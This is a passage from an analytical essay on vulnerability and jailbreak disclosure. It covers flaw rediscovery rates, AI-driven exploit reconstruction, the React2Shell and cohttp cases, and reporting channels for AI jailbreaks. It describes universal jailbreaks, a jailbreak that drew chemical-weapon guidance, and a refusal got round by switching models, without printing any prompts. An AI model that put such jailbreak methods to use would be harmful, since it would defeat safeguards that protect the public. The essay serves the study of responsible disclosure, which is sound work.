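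It does not follow that a long embargo is safe once the early weeks have passed, because a second finder can use the flaw until people install a fix. Take 1,000 Android flaws, of which 139 have a second finder after one month and 202 after three. Extending the embargo from one month to three gives the first 139 finders two more months each, or 278 finder-months. The 63 later finders get about one month each, or 63 finder-months. About four-fifths of the added exposure comes from people who already had the flaw when the extension began. (If the true one-month share is only 5.7 percent, they account for a little under half.)

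About 20 percent of the Chrome flaws that had been rediscovered once were rediscovered again, as were around 30 percent of those in Firefox and Android. These shares are higher than the chance of a first rediscovery, which suggests that a flaw two people have found is easy to find. A developer who receives a second report during an embargo therefore has good reason to release the fix sooner, since a third person may find the flaw and not report it.

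### How often the second finder is an attacker

The duplicates in these studies come from people who chose to report flaws. Using them to estimate the risk from attackers assumes that attackers search the same software equally hard, with similar skill, and find similar flaws.

To test part of this assumption, Atefi and colleagues compared the flaws that attackers had exploited in Chromium and Firefox with those that outside bug hunters had reported. They identified 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, well under 1 percent of the reports in each case. All 37 Chromium flaws affected the public versions, compared with 78.9 percent of the flaws that hunters reported. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component that hunters rarely reported on. Attackers and hunters seem to look for somewhat different things, although 55 flaws are too few for firm conclusions, and the count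 excludes exploitation that went unnoticed.

Attackers sometimes find flaws before they are publicly recorded. In a review of AI in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Of the flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of their first public record, between 24 and 30 percent in each year from 2022 to 2026 were already in it on or before the day that record appeared. This shows that the third claim is true of some flaws, but the figure is a share of exploited flaws, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how likely attackers are to find any particular one.

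A rediscovery rate is also a poor substitute for r, the share of attackers who would have a technique without publication. If one attacker in a hundred finds a flaw and tells no one, someone has rediscovered it, but r is only 1 percent.

### What AI changes

Rescorla's assumption of random order becomes less plausible when thousands of people ask similar language models to examine the same code. In the spring of 2026, open-source maintainers began describing the result on the mailing list. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during embargoes. Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, was seeing duplicates from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that maybe a third of its valid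 security bugs had been reported more than once.

These are impressions from busy maintainers, and none describes a counting method. But they come from separate projects, and Bagnall's estimate is well above the 2017 figure of 12.7 percent. According to Lbath and colleagues, Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. Lbath and colleagues also describe a PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks and that attackers tried to exploit before the embargo ended. Those attackers may have found the flaw themselves, or they may have learned of it from a leak, which would not be rediscovery.

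In June, Valsorda (2026) argued in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that attackers don't need to read a disclosure because "they can ask their own LLM". He used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, where he taught new members that vulnerability reports deserved special treatment because the finder offered scarce insight and kept quiet while the team wrote a fix. He now thinks that both the insight and the silence are worth much less. He expects attackers to have the same difficulty as defenders in working out which of a model's many findings are real.

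His argument requires models to find much the same flaws for everyone. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by the security company Snyk, ran each model five times on the same small JavaScript programs. Of the flaws found by both the models and Snyk's own scanner, 85 percent turned up in all five runs. Of the models' other reports, some of which were probably false alarms, only 14 percent did, and nearly half appeared just once. Models therefore seem to converge on flaws that a conventional scanner can find, but it is less clear that they converge on subtler ones.

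Attackers also need models as good as the finder's. Valsorda concedes in a footnote that this is only "sort of" true, but expects open models to catch up within one to three months. Lbath and colleagues estimate a longer delay of about eight months, based on when open-weight models matched closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks. Other evaluators put the gap at four to seven months.

This difference matters for embargoes, which commonly last 90 days. If only the best restricted model can find a flaw, the developer may be able to fix it before attackers can find it with open-weight models. If an ordinary public model can find it, the developer has no such head start, and Valsorda's argument is much stronger.

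#### Finding AI-discovered flaws again

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva et al., 2026) tested whether weaker models could find flaws that AI had found first. It used 95 public flaws that the AI system of AISLE, a company that sells such tools, had discovered in eight open-source projects. Ten inexpensive models, five of them open-weight, examined the code as it stood before the fixes. Each model made four passes with a security briefing on the code and four without. A stronger model judged the reports and gave credit only when a report identified the same code path, cause, attack condition and impact as the known flaw.

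In four passes, the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, and the best open-weight model found 62. All the runs together found 85. A single pass found about two-thirds of what the same model found in four, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by trying again. Switching models helped more than rerunning the same one, since one pass from each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average.

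The median model found 81 percent of the flaws in JavaScript projects but only 31 percent of those in projects written in C, such as OpenSSL. When the models had the briefing, there were 11 flaws that none of the ten models found, and nine of those were in C projects.

Everyone who worked on the study had ties to AISLE, which also supplied the flaws and the scanner's design. Simecek and colleagues acknowledge this and released their data so others can check it. A more serious limitation for the rediscovery argument is that they told each model which files to examine, usually fewer than a thousand lines in all, whereas an attacker starting from scratch has to search the whole project. The flaws were also public, so they may have been in the models' training data, and an AI system had already found all of them.

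The cost of searching more widely would not stop many attackers. Twelve passes with three inexpensive models cost $66 for all 95 tasks, or about 70 cents per task, so searching a thousand similar groups of files might cost around $700. Sorting the results would be harder. The models produced three to four distinct findings for every flaw they rediscovered, even though every task contained a real flaw. Most files in a real project contain none, so the share of useful findings would probably be much lower. HoF-Bench is good evidence that weaker models can recognise many of these flaws when given the right files, but it does not measure how often attackers would find them.

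#### Exploiting and repairing nonpublic flaws

The October 2026 study *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* avoids most of the doubt about training data because its tasks include flaws that the researchers had reported privately and that nobody had yet fixed or made public. AI agents had to exploit or repair a flaw, and automatic tests scored their attempts from 0 to 1. On the attacks, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60. Agents with open-weight models can therefore exploit at least some flaws that have no public write-up.

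This is still not a rediscovery rate, because the researchers chose the software and built each task around a known flaw. The study is more useful for judging whether defenders have acted in time. In 92 of 524 test intervals, the original exploit no longer worked but another one did. In a separate experiment, the attacking agent could read each repair before responding, and it won 115 of 117 rounds. These wins show that the danger can continue after the first patch is released. They don't show that nearly every AI-written repair is insecure, because some came from repairs that broke the program and many rounds were part of the same contest.

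#### Attacks in the public record

If attackers were already rediscovering many more flaws with AI, a growing share of known attacks should come before disclosure. Lbath and colleagues found no such trend. The share of exploited flaws that entered the government catalogue on or before the day their public record was published stayed between 24 and 30 percent through 2026, although the 2026 figures cover only flaws with records published by mid-July. The number of people and organisations credited with finding flaws rose from 3,987 in the first ten months of 2025 to 10,326 in the same months of 2026.

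AI has therefore probably considerably strengthened the first claim, that someone else will find the flaw. The evidence that attackers now find flaws sooner is weaker. They may not yet be using these models widely, or the catalogue may miss what they do. A developer planning an embargo should not rely on the delay continuing, because attackers can use many of the tools that produce the duplicate reports.

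### Adversarial prompts

All of these rates come from software, and nobody seems to have measured a rediscovery rate for adversarial prompts. One difficulty is deciding when two prompts are the same. Two reports of a software flaw match if they identify the same mistake in the same code, and one repair usually fixes both. But two prompts can use the same trick without sharing a word.

Several visitors to the library chatbot might independently think of the crossword trick, but hardly any two would write the same prompt for it.

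The contrast is sharper for prompts that a program has tuned by trial and error. If the program chooses a sequence of 20 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible sequences. Two programs starting from different random points would almost never arrive at the same one, even if an enormous number of sequences work.

However, an attacker doesn't need the same sequence, only one that has the same effect. The rediscovery argument for prompts is therefore best read as claiming that attackers would soon find something equally effective without the publication. How plausible this is depends on the defence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading models, which suggests that withholding any one of them would have achieved little. But if someone found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's two-stage classifier, others might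 need a long time to find one as effective, and publishing the prompt could help them a great deal.

A prompt's value to attackers also depends on how they access the target model. If they can download the model, they could easily replace the prompt because they can test new ones in private. The same prompt could be valuable against a hosted model, because the developer can close their accounts.

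Chao and colleagues point out that the code for most jailbreaking attacks was already public, which supports the claim that attackers could rediscover the techniques. It supports releasing the most effective prompts less strongly, because attackers would still need time to run the code, discard the failures and check what works on other models.

Developers could measure rediscovery by treating two jailbreak reports as the same if a filter trained only on the first would have blocked the second. This resembles the rule for software, where two reports count as the same vulnerability if one fix resolves both. If a developer received reports of 20 techniques in a year and independent researchers reported 5 of them again before the filter changed, the rediscovery rate would be 25 percent. The developer could also use the report dates to check whether the repeats came in the first few weeks after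 the original report, as they did for Chrome.

A researcher with a single new jailbreak can run a smaller test by asking several colleagues who have not seen the prompt to attack the same safeguard for a week, with the tools and access an attacker would have. If most of them find the technique, the rediscovery argument for publishing a description of it is strong, though the argument is weaker for publishing a finely tuned prompt. If none of them finds it, the researcher has little basis for saying that attackers would soon have found it anyway.

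## Rebuilding an attack from partial information

If those colleagues have read even the title of the researcher's paper, the test no longer measures rediscovery, because they are rebuilding the attack from a clue instead of finding it independently.

Rediscovery rates matter most to someone deciding whether to keep a weakness secret. Authors who choose partial disclosure instead describe the attack but withhold the code or the exact prompts. This protects people only if the withheld part is hard to recreate.

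Suppose a paper reports that the library chatbot gives away the murderers' names in mystery novels when someone disguises the question as a word puzzle, but leaves out the prompts. Most readers could write a working prompt within minutes, so the redaction achieves almost nothing. Redaction is much more effective when the missing part is a string of word fragments that took a program a week to tune.

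A researcher could check this before publication by giving three groups the same target and tools. The first group would know nothing about the attack, the second would have the redacted paper and the third would have the complete one. If 10, 80 and 90 percent of them succeed within a day, the redacted paper raises attackers' success rate by 70 percentage points, and the missing details would add only 10 more. The test would be quick to run with AI agents in place of people.

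### Madhavapeddy's account

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, fixed a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. The flaw allowed path traversal, in which a visitor gets a server to send files from outside the folder it shares. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes what happened before the fix came out.

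Someone had used Claude Fable to find the flaw and had reported it privately. Before examining the patch in detail, Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to look for this kind of problem in the affected code. Fable refused on security grounds, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro complied and found several related issues. His agent then wrote an exploit and tested it on a local server in under a minute.

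He posted the fix publicly so that other programmers could review it. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving path-traversal requests. OCaml's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), the official advisory, dates the report to 11 August, the public fix to 14 August and the release to 20 August. For the six days between the fix and the release, anyone could read about the flaw in the version people were using.

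Madhavapeddy concluded that embargoes no longer provide extra time, because an agent needs only a broad direction to search in. Willison (2026) agreed that this speed appears incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, wrote that a "mere rumor" is enough for an agent to find an exploit. Neither Willison nor Schneier reported a test of his own, so the three posts provide evidence from only one case.

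Willison also quoted Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. The project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and over 40 in one month of 2026, and about three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. These figures show how overloaded maintainers are, but they don't measure how quickly attackers turn hints into exploits.

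Madhavapeddy showed that an agent with a good hint can produce an exploit within minutes. But he knew both the kind of flaw and the code that contained it, which is more than most rumours provide. It is also hard to tell how much the hint helped, since another model had already found the flaw, perhaps without a hint.

The requests to his website are weaker evidence that rumours help people rebuild an attack, because they followed a public patch that showed exactly which lines were wrong. Some may also have been coincidental, since automated scanners have tried path traversal on web servers for decades. If such requests reached the site once an hour on average, the chance of at least one arriving in any given ten minutes would be about 15 percent. If they averaged one a day, the chance would be under 1 percent.

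Madhavapeddy also cites figures showing that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus 7 days, meaning that exploitation came a week before the patch on average. Attackers cannot learn from a patch that has not been released, so the negative average points to independent discovery or leaks. His example of marimo, a programming notebook, is more relevant because attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in it nine hours after the advisory, although no proof of concept was public.

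### Tests on published flaws

Several experiments have measured how often agents can rebuild an exploit from a public record. Madhavapeddy cites one by Fang and colleagues in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87 percent) when it had their descriptions and one (7 percent) when it did not. Giving the agent working exploit code along with the descriptions could therefore have added at most two successes.

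In larger tests, automated systems fail to reproduce a greater share of flaws, which leaves more for redaction to protect. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system tested on 617 flaws from two benchmarks. It produced working exploits for 82.9 percent of the flaws in one and 54.3 percent in the other. *FORGE* (2026) reports that CVE-GENIE, a system introduced in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), reproduced 51 percent of 841 flaws at $2.77 per flaw.

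An attacker might do better than CVE-GENIE did. Of its roughly 410 failures, 198 came from limits on time or cost, 110 from trouble setting up the vulnerable software and 52 from other technical errors. More time and money would probably have turned some of these failures into successes.

On the other hand, public records of flaws often link to the patch, and some of the exploits may have been in the models' training data. A redacted paper about a new attack offers neither advantage. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found that agents handled flaws in simple libraries well but consistently failed on services with several components and a login. They also did poorly when information was incomplete, as it is in a redacted paper. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this result is a poor guide to their current abilities.

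Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on adversarial prompts. Authors often withhold a collection but print a single example to illustrate it. An attacker could generate variants from that example, as Peng and colleagues did to train their filter.

### React2Shell

The React2Shell attacks of December 2025 show what withholding details can achieve against real attackers. React2Shell was a flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites, that let strangers run their own code on a server. Lachlan Davidson reported it on 29 November. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was working with hosting companies on temporary protections. The team released the fix on 3 December with a short description and promised more details once people had installed it (React, 2025). Davidson also withheld his exploit to give people time to patch (*React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, 2025).

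Others soon supplied the missing details. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) tracked the exploits as they appeared, and *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, reconstructed the attacks on one server.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December, 03:25 | Fake exploits are spreading | Davidson |
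| 4 December, 21:30 | Another researcher's working exploit is public | Rapid7 |
| 5 December | Davidson publishes his exploit, and Metasploit has a module | Rapid7 |
| 5 December, 06:52 | Attackers install currency-mining software on the Japanese server | JPCERT/CC |
| 5 December, 15:00 | The US government lists the flaw as exploited | Rapid7 |

Accounts of when the first attacks occurred differ, but they are compatible because each company sees only part of the internet. Moses, writing for Amazon, reports attempts within hours of the disclosure on 3 December. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, had no reports of exploitation that day, and the monitoring company GreyNoise saw its first attempts on 5 December. Bitsight's *CVE-2025-55182* describes scouting on 4 December and exploitation attempts a day later.

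Amazon linked the early attempts to groups with ties to the Chinese state. But Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reports that attackers were using public exploits, even faulty ones. An early attempt therefore doesn't prove that the attacker had rebuilt a working exploit.

The patch had been out for about 30 hours when the first working public exploit appeared, but many network owners had not installed it. This chronology also contradicts McKee's account in SC Media that attackers breached networks before their owners could patch.

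The redaction delayed attackers who could not write the exploit themselves by roughly those 30 hours. Such attackers seem to have mattered, since Rapid7 reported on 8 December that attempts on its decoy servers used the same technique as the exploit published on 4 December. The Japanese server received suspicious requests from more than 100 addresses in three days, and several groups broke in. GreyNoise adds that the Metasploit module contributed to the rapid uptake.

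Davidson could not have made the delay much longer by himself. A redaction lasts only until somebody who can rebuild the attack publishes it. If 200 people can rebuild it and each has a 1 percent chance of publishing on a given day, the chance that at least one publishes that day is 87 percent.

A fix can also lead people to flaws that the original finder never reported. On 11 December, React (2025) announced that researchers trying to break the patches had found two more vulnerabilities, neither of which let an attacker run code. Users who had already updated had to update again.

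### The dispute over proofs of concept

McKee worries most that if only attackers have an exploit, a security team cannot tell whether its alarms would go off. He adds that defenders can now use an AI model to turn an exploit into detection rules within seconds. He accepts that unskilled attackers will run the code too, but considers skilled attackers with private exploits the greater danger.

React2Shell offers some support for this. Davidson warned that the fake exploits worked only on sites whose programmers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions. A defender who tried one on a vulnerable site and saw it fail might wrongly have concluded that the site was safe, whereas a genuine exploit would have shown that it was vulnerable. Rapid7's scanner could at first report only a potential exposure. The company replaced this with a normal check on 5 December, the day after the working exploit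 appeared.

Defenders could still find unpatched servers without the exploit. By the evening of 4 December, the security company Assetnote had a scanner that Davidson called very effective at this. It could not tell whether a hosting company's protections already covered an unpatched server, so some of its alarms were false. But an owner who sees such an alarm can install the patch without having the exploit.

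Detection rules do not always require public code either. Davidson said some customers were protected from the moment of disclosure because the vendors had worked privately with firewall and hosting companies. McKee's argument is strongest for defenders outside such arrangements, and for those who cannot patch quickly and must rely on detection. He also has a professional interest in the question, because his employer, Rapid7, maintains Metasploit.

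Publishing the exploit a week or two after the fix would keep much of this benefit. Defenders could still check their patches and write rules for later attacks, and fewer servers would be vulnerable when unskilled attackers got the code. For React2Shell, this was no longer an option within 30 hours, and after that Davidson's own exploit could do little more harm.

### Disclosure fatigue

Even a flaw that few attackers can exploit takes up defenders' time if it makes the news. In *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please* (December 2026), Assetnote co-founder Shubham Shah complained that researchers were promoting AI-discovered flaws that could not plausibly lead to mass attacks. He fears that exhausted defenders will respond more slowly when a serious flaw appears.

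React2Shell shows how harmful such a delay could be. Attackers were on the Japanese server about 39 hours after the disclosure. A team that had learned to wait three days before reacting to headlines would have been too late, though patching within a day would have been soon enough.

Shah proposes judging whether a flaw is an emergency by how likely it is to lead to mass compromise and how easy it is to exploit. He counts React2Shell as an emergency because one or two requests were enough to exploit it. He does not count PHP2Shell, the pair of PHP flaws that the language's maintainers patched on 21 October 2026, or java4shell, a flaw in Java, though he still wants people to patch them.

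The evidence on PHP2Shell mostly supports him. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, describes mass activity soon after the patches came out, but much of it may have failed. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) recorded attempts from only nine addresses across a network of decoys in the first 48 hours, far fewer than the hundred or more that tried the single Japanese server. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* supports the same conclusion.

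Yet a flaw that is poorly suited to mass attacks can still do serious damage to chosen targets. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers used PHP2Shell to compromise 24 firewalls and breach a network linked to the US government. Shah's tests are more relevant to the owner of an ordinary website than to an organisation that foreign governments want to break into.

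He objects to publicity and does not tell researchers to withhold technical details. Redaction can make fatigue worse, because defenders who read that a flaw is "critical" but cannot see how an attack works cannot apply his second test. A researcher can avoid this by stating plainly which systems are vulnerable, what access an attacker needs and how often the attack succeeds, without releasing the code.

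### Publish everything or publish nothing

If a clue is enough to rebuild an attack, partial disclosure loses its purpose. Some would therefore publish everything, because redaction no longer stops attackers and only deprives defenders of the details. Others would publish nothing until a fix is deployed, because even a vague warning gives attackers what they need. The better choice depends largely on how fast people patch compared with how fast attackers can rebuild the attack.

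Suppose that a fix comes out together with the description, and that half of the remaining vulnerable servers install it in every period of length h. After time t, a share 2^(−t/h) of the servers is still vulnerable. Total exposure is the number of days on which a vulnerable server faces a working exploit, summed over all servers. If redaction delays attackers by a time R, it prevents a share 1 − 2^(−R/h) of this exposure.

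| Time to rebuild the attack | Half patch each day | Half patch each week | Half patch each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 30 hours | 58% | 12% | 3% |
| 7 days | 99% | 50% | 15% |

A delay of 30 hours is therefore valuable for software that updates itself and nearly worthless for software that people neglect to update. The model weights every day of exposure equally, so it underestimates the value of a short delay if attackers do most of their damage in the first few days.

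Patching speeds vary widely in practice. Google builds small, frequent updates into Chrome, but Madhavapeddy notes that OCaml's maintainers do not control the machines that run their software. In the first days of React2Shell, Bitsight estimated that over half of the exposed servers were vulnerable. Arghire writes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

The time needed to rebuild an attack also differs between attackers. A state team may need an hour and an amateur may never manage it, so redaction can keep working against amateurs long after it fails against the state team. AI is narrowing this difference. Moses describes a criminal who used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Bill and Jones (2026), in *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell*, found malware written entirely by AI that exploited React2Shell. But they found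 it two months after working exploits became public, so their finding does not show that an amateur's AI could have rebuilt the attack from React's description.

Publishing nothing until a fix is deployed works only if the vulnerability stays secret and people can install the fix without learning what it repairs. PHP2Shell leaked, and Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit it four days before the patches. With open-source software, anyone can read the patch for clues to the vulnerability. "Deployed" is also a vague deadline, because if administrators patch half of the remaining vulnerable servers each month, one in eight is still vulnerable after three months.

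Open-source maintainers can at least shorten the dangerous period. According to a comment on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy proposes developing fixes in private, releasing software continuously and filtering attacks before they reach unpatched servers. Developing the fix in private would have removed the six-day gap in his case.

Secrecy is much more practical for jailbreaks of a hosted model, because attackers cannot read the developer's new filter and see only that some prompts have stopped working. A researcher loses little by waiting for that filter, provided the developer builds it. If the jailbreak also works on open-weight models, the researcher has to judge whether a description would let amateurs rebuild the prompt. When an agent with ordinary tools can rebuild it from the redacted paper in an afternoon, withholding the prompt offers little protection, and the researcher has to decide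 whether to publish the description.

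## Coordinated disclosure to developers

A researcher can tell the developer about a jailbreak privately before publishing any description of it. Chao and colleagues did this with their prompts, and people who publish collections of jailbreak prompts often cite a private warning as evidence that the release was responsible. The warning's value as evidence depends on what the developer did with it and on who else needed to be warned.

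### From private report to publication

The process usually has six steps: a private report, an acknowledgement, a severity assessment, a fix, notice to other affected parties, and publication.

A vulnerability report should let the developer reproduce the weakness. For an ordinary program, such as a café's ordering system, the researcher only has to name the faulty line and an order that triggers the fault. A language model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, so Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends stating how often the undesirable output appears.

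The developer can also use that figure to check a fix. Suppose a jailbreak of the library chatbot worked in 14 of 20 tries. If it works in none of 20 after the fix, the new filter is almost certainly helping. But if it originally worked only 5 percent of the time, an unchanged chatbot would have a 36 percent chance of blocking all 20 tries.

The developer then acknowledges the report. Valsorda writes that open-source maintainers have traditionally replied quickly, reported their progress and given credit in return for the researcher's silence. A developer who replies late may already be working on the problem. PHP's maintainers took four weeks to acknowledge Wiz's report of 24 August 2026, but the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the Foundation, which pays many of PHP's developers, had made the flaw its top priority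 on 11 August, when other researchers reported it. Without a reply, Wiz could not have known that anyone was working on the flaw.

Assessing severity is slow because somebody has to reproduce the weakness. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) writes that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce it before anyone gives a verdict. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

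Once developers have a fix, they may need to tell other people before announcing it. In PHP's case, these included the distributors who package the language for different operating systems. For a jailbreak, they are the developers of other models that the same prompt works on. Publication comes last, when users learn what to install or avoid and the researcher can describe the work. A deadline keeps developers from postponing publication indefinitely.

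### What prior notice justifies

PHP's maintainers knew about one of the two flaws they patched in October 2026 long before anyone reported it to them. A developer found the first signs of it in 2024 while repairing a different fault. The security team thought attackers might be able to exploit the flaw but knew of no working method. It developed several possible fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

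On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a way to use the flaw to run code on a server. The maintainers released a fix ten weeks later. They had known of the flaw for about two years, but it became urgent only when someone showed what an attacker could do with it. A benchmark author who privately tells a developer that its filter misses 30 percent of attacks may therefore achieve less than one who also sends working examples.

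One developer's fix doesn't protect the users of other products. Suppose a set of prompts defeats models from five companies, and each company has an independent 80 percent chance of fixing the problem before the deadline. The chance that all five fix it is 33 percent, and on average one company is still exposed when the prompts are published. This assumes that the researcher told all five, but companies that run their own copies of an open-weight model may not have heard about the problem.

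Prior notice gives a developer a fair chance to protect its users and removes one objection to publication, that the researcher surprised the people best placed to help. It does not make a working prompt less dangerous. Authors who cite prior notice to justify publication should state which developers they told and when, what they sent, who replied, and whether the fix stopped new variants. Readers need these details to judge the release, and the sentence "we notified the affected companies" leaves most of them out.

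### Reporting a jailbreak in August 2026

Researchers can notify a developer only if someone there will receive the report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* by Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the ways to report jailbreaks in August 2026 and found three main problems. Many developers had no official channel, most existing programmes required broad non-disclosure agreements (contracts that forbid people to reveal what they find), and developers graded the severity of flaws in their own systems, often using criteria that outsiders could not see.

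These were the main channels at three leading companies:

| Channel | What it accepts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The researcher must be accepted and sign an agreement covering all prompts, replies, findings and communications |
| Anthropic's equivalent programme | The same kinds of jailbreak | The researcher must be accepted and needs consent to disclose even a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed |
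| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone may report, without payment or a non-disclosure agreement; researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing and may tell other affected developers |
| Google's in-product forms | Complaints about a particular reply | No promise of action, and no way to describe the method behind a jailbreak |

Ordinary security channels often do not cover jailbreaks. OpenAI excludes them from its policy on technical vulnerabilities and directs people to "dedicated channels" for AI safety problems. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

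*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found similar gaps across a wider group of vendors. Forty-four percent had policies that did not discuss AI, and another 39 percent dismissed AI-related reports or had no means of receiving them. Only about one in six specified which AI problems they would accept reports about.

The most troubling case in the August review is Barton-Cooper's own report to xAI. The company's security programme told people to send problems with its models to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

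Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may encourage this kind of silence, since a company that documents a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew. Legal scholars have warned about this incentive, but nothing shows that it explains xAI's silence, which could also have resulted from an understaffed safety team.

The case also shows why deadlines work poorly for the most dangerous jailbreaks. A deadline puts pressure on a software company because the researcher may publish the flaw when it expires. Barton-Cooper could hardly have published a method for obtaining chemical-weapon instructions, and any company that received such a report could have guessed that. A researcher in this position can still announce that the jailbreak exists and that nobody replied, which puts some pressure on the company without giving attackers the prompt.

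Both authors have a stake in this subject. Barton-Cooper's work went unanswered, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release. They want developers to pay for more outside testing, which could benefit organisations like FAR.AI. This is a reason to scrutinise their proposals, but it matters less for their account of the programmes' terms, which they mostly quote. Gleave also depends on developers for access, which gives him some reason not to offend them.

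### Why developers want confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the main reason for confidentiality: attackers could use a jailbreak published before the developer has a fix. In reports about weapons, the model's replies may also be dangerous, and changing the model doesn't make leaked instructions safe. A prompt that one company has blocked may still work on a competitor's model. These are good reasons to keep some prompts and replies secret even after a fix.

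The reasons for confidentiality do not justify everything the agreements forbid. A researcher could reveal, without helping anyone build a weapon, that a universal jailbreak existed and that the developer took three months to block it. The agreements also leave unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Keeping the weakness confidential could directly harm that company's users.

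Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower confidentiality agreements. Researchers would still keep full prompts and harmful replies confidential, but they could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could alert governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want each developer to publish its grading criteria, and an independent expert to hear appeals.

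They attribute the openness of Anthropic's cyber programme to outside pressure, because Anthropic set it up after the government suspended Fable 5. That is plausible, but the subject matter could also explain some of the difference. Programmers can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, but nobody can change the chemistry that makes a weapon work. This would be a reason to keep the contents of a weapons report secret, but not its existence.

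Strict terms may also drive away the people developers want to hear from. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asks in the August review why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Some jailbreakers post their findings on social media instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Nobody seems to have counted how many reports the agreements prevent.

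### Legal risks for researchers

A researcher who tries to make a model produce harmful output usually breaks the developer's usage policy, even when the aim is to report the problem. Companies often offer a safe harbour to people who report ordinary security flaws, promising not to take legal action against anyone who follows certain rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this promise may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because many programmes exclude them. A researcher who reports a jailbreak may therefore have to rely on the company's goodwill.

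Researchers who use AI models to test other people's software face a different problem. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven US states, and four of the bills had become law by August 2026. Although none of the ten regulates security researchers or makes them liable, none contains a safe harbour for authorised, good-faith research that uses an advanced model.

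The bills mostly require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Some of those risks involve cyberattacks, and a request from an authorized tester can look exactly like one from an attacker. A legal duty to reduce these risks gives developers one more reason to refuse both. Disclose.io calls this an inference, not a requirement of the bills, and acknowledges that developers were already refusing such requests before legislators wrote the bills.

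As written, the bills concern disasters far larger than any ordinary security test could cause. California's law, for example, covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io worries that developers will comply by restricting any capability that could in theory lead to such a disaster, which would affect ordinary testers too.

The wording of the bills makes some difference. A Michigan bill refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not distinguish an attacker from a tester with permission. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, so an authorised test is not a cyberattack. This is clearer, but it does not prohibit a developer from treating the test as misuse. It also would not help someone who jailbreaks a model against the developer's rules, because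 their main worry is the usage policy.

A safe harbour with narrow conditions could solve much of this. It might protect a researcher who stops after demonstrating the problem, keeps dangerous replies private and reports promptly. These conditions would exclude somebody who collects weapon instructions and later claims it was research.

### Transluce's policy and the AEF-1 standard

Organisations that specialise in evaluating AI systems also need to decide when to notify developers. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, treats two kinds of problem differently in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026.

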